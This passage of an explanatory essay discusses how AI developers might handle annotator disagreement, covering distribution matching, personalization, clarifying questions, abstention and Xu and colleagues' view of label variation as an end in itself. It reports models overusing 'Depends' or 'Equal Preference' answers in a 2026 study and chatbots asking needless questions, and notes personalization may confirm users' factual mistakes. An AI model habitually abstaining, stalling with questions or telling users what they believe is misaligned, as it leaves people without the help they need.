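Under all these targets, the chatbot responds to everyone in the same way. One alternative is to match the distribution of human responses, which Xu and colleagues connect with Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 roadmap for pluralistic alignment. A chatbot that did this would give the short necklace answer 60 percent of the time and the long one 40 percent. Both preferences would be represented, but users would often get the answer they didn't prefer. The average value would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 from always giving the short answer. Matching a distribution makes more sense when the aim is to portray a population, for example in a simulated survey.

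If the chatbot could always tell which answer a user wanted, personalization would give everyone a value of 1. If it guesses correctly for a share *a* of each group, the average value is *a*, so guessing beats asking only when *a* is above 0.7. Past conversations might make its guesses accurate enough. Personalization is reasonable for matters of taste, but much harder to justify for matters of fact, where adapting to each user may confirm their mistakes.

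A single response can sometimes serve both groups, for example by giving a one-line recommendation with the full comparison below it. That won't work for every request, since an essay can't both argue one side without qualification and give a balanced view.

Asking the user helps when their wishes are unclear, but it does little to settle a dispute about whether an insult to people who share an opinion is toxic. Asking also takes time, and a chatbot trained to value questions too highly will ask them when the request is clear.

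Models can overuse the option not to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 language models choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference". The models gave one of those two answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Some small models also gave them on nearly all of a set of concrete dilemmas.

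Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often hide the lack of a settled preference. When they let models decline to rank values in the abstract, the remaining rankings were usually better at predicting the models' forced choices in dilemmas. For one large model, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below, because they made so few choices. Abstaining therefore removes weak preferences from the data, but a chatbot that almost always abstains is of little use to someone who has to act.

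### Is variation worth keeping for its own sake?

Xu and colleagues go beyond choosing a fair way to combine people's judgements, and argue that human label variation should now count as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They say researchers first treated this variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models. If variation is valuable in itself, there is still a reason to keep it when doing so no longer improves accuracy.

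Their practical proposals mostly concern preference data. They want developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, publish each annotator's choices, and collect ratings and written feedback as well as comparisons. They also want training to produce a range of behaviors for people to choose from, instead of a single "best" one. They acknowledge that these measures would cost more, but most of them are worthwhile even for a developer who values variation among annotators only as information.

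The stronger claim depends on why people disagree. When two annotators weigh honesty against kindness differently, merging their answers loses information about what people value. Xu and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to tell such variation from mistakes. Disagreements caused by ignorance of a fact or a gap in a rule are also a problem for their view. The annotators may have split over the word "group" because it is unclear, not because they held different values. In that case, the developer can add a sentence clarifying the word without losing anything of obvious value, although people may care a great deal about which sentence she adds.

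Some disagreements still require a single decision. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling. They argue that the court can still preserve disagreement by publishing dissenting opinions, which hold the court to account and may guide later cases. An AI system could likewise record the competing views alongside its decision.

The developer's toxicity filter is in the same position as the court, since the "head examined" comment either appears on the news site or doesn't. She can store the six-to-four split, let the commenter appeal, or publish the comment behind a warning, but she still needs a threshold for removal. The comment is removed if the threshold is half of her annotators calling it toxic, but stays up if she requires seven in ten because she thinks silencing a harmless remark is worse than leaving up a rude one.
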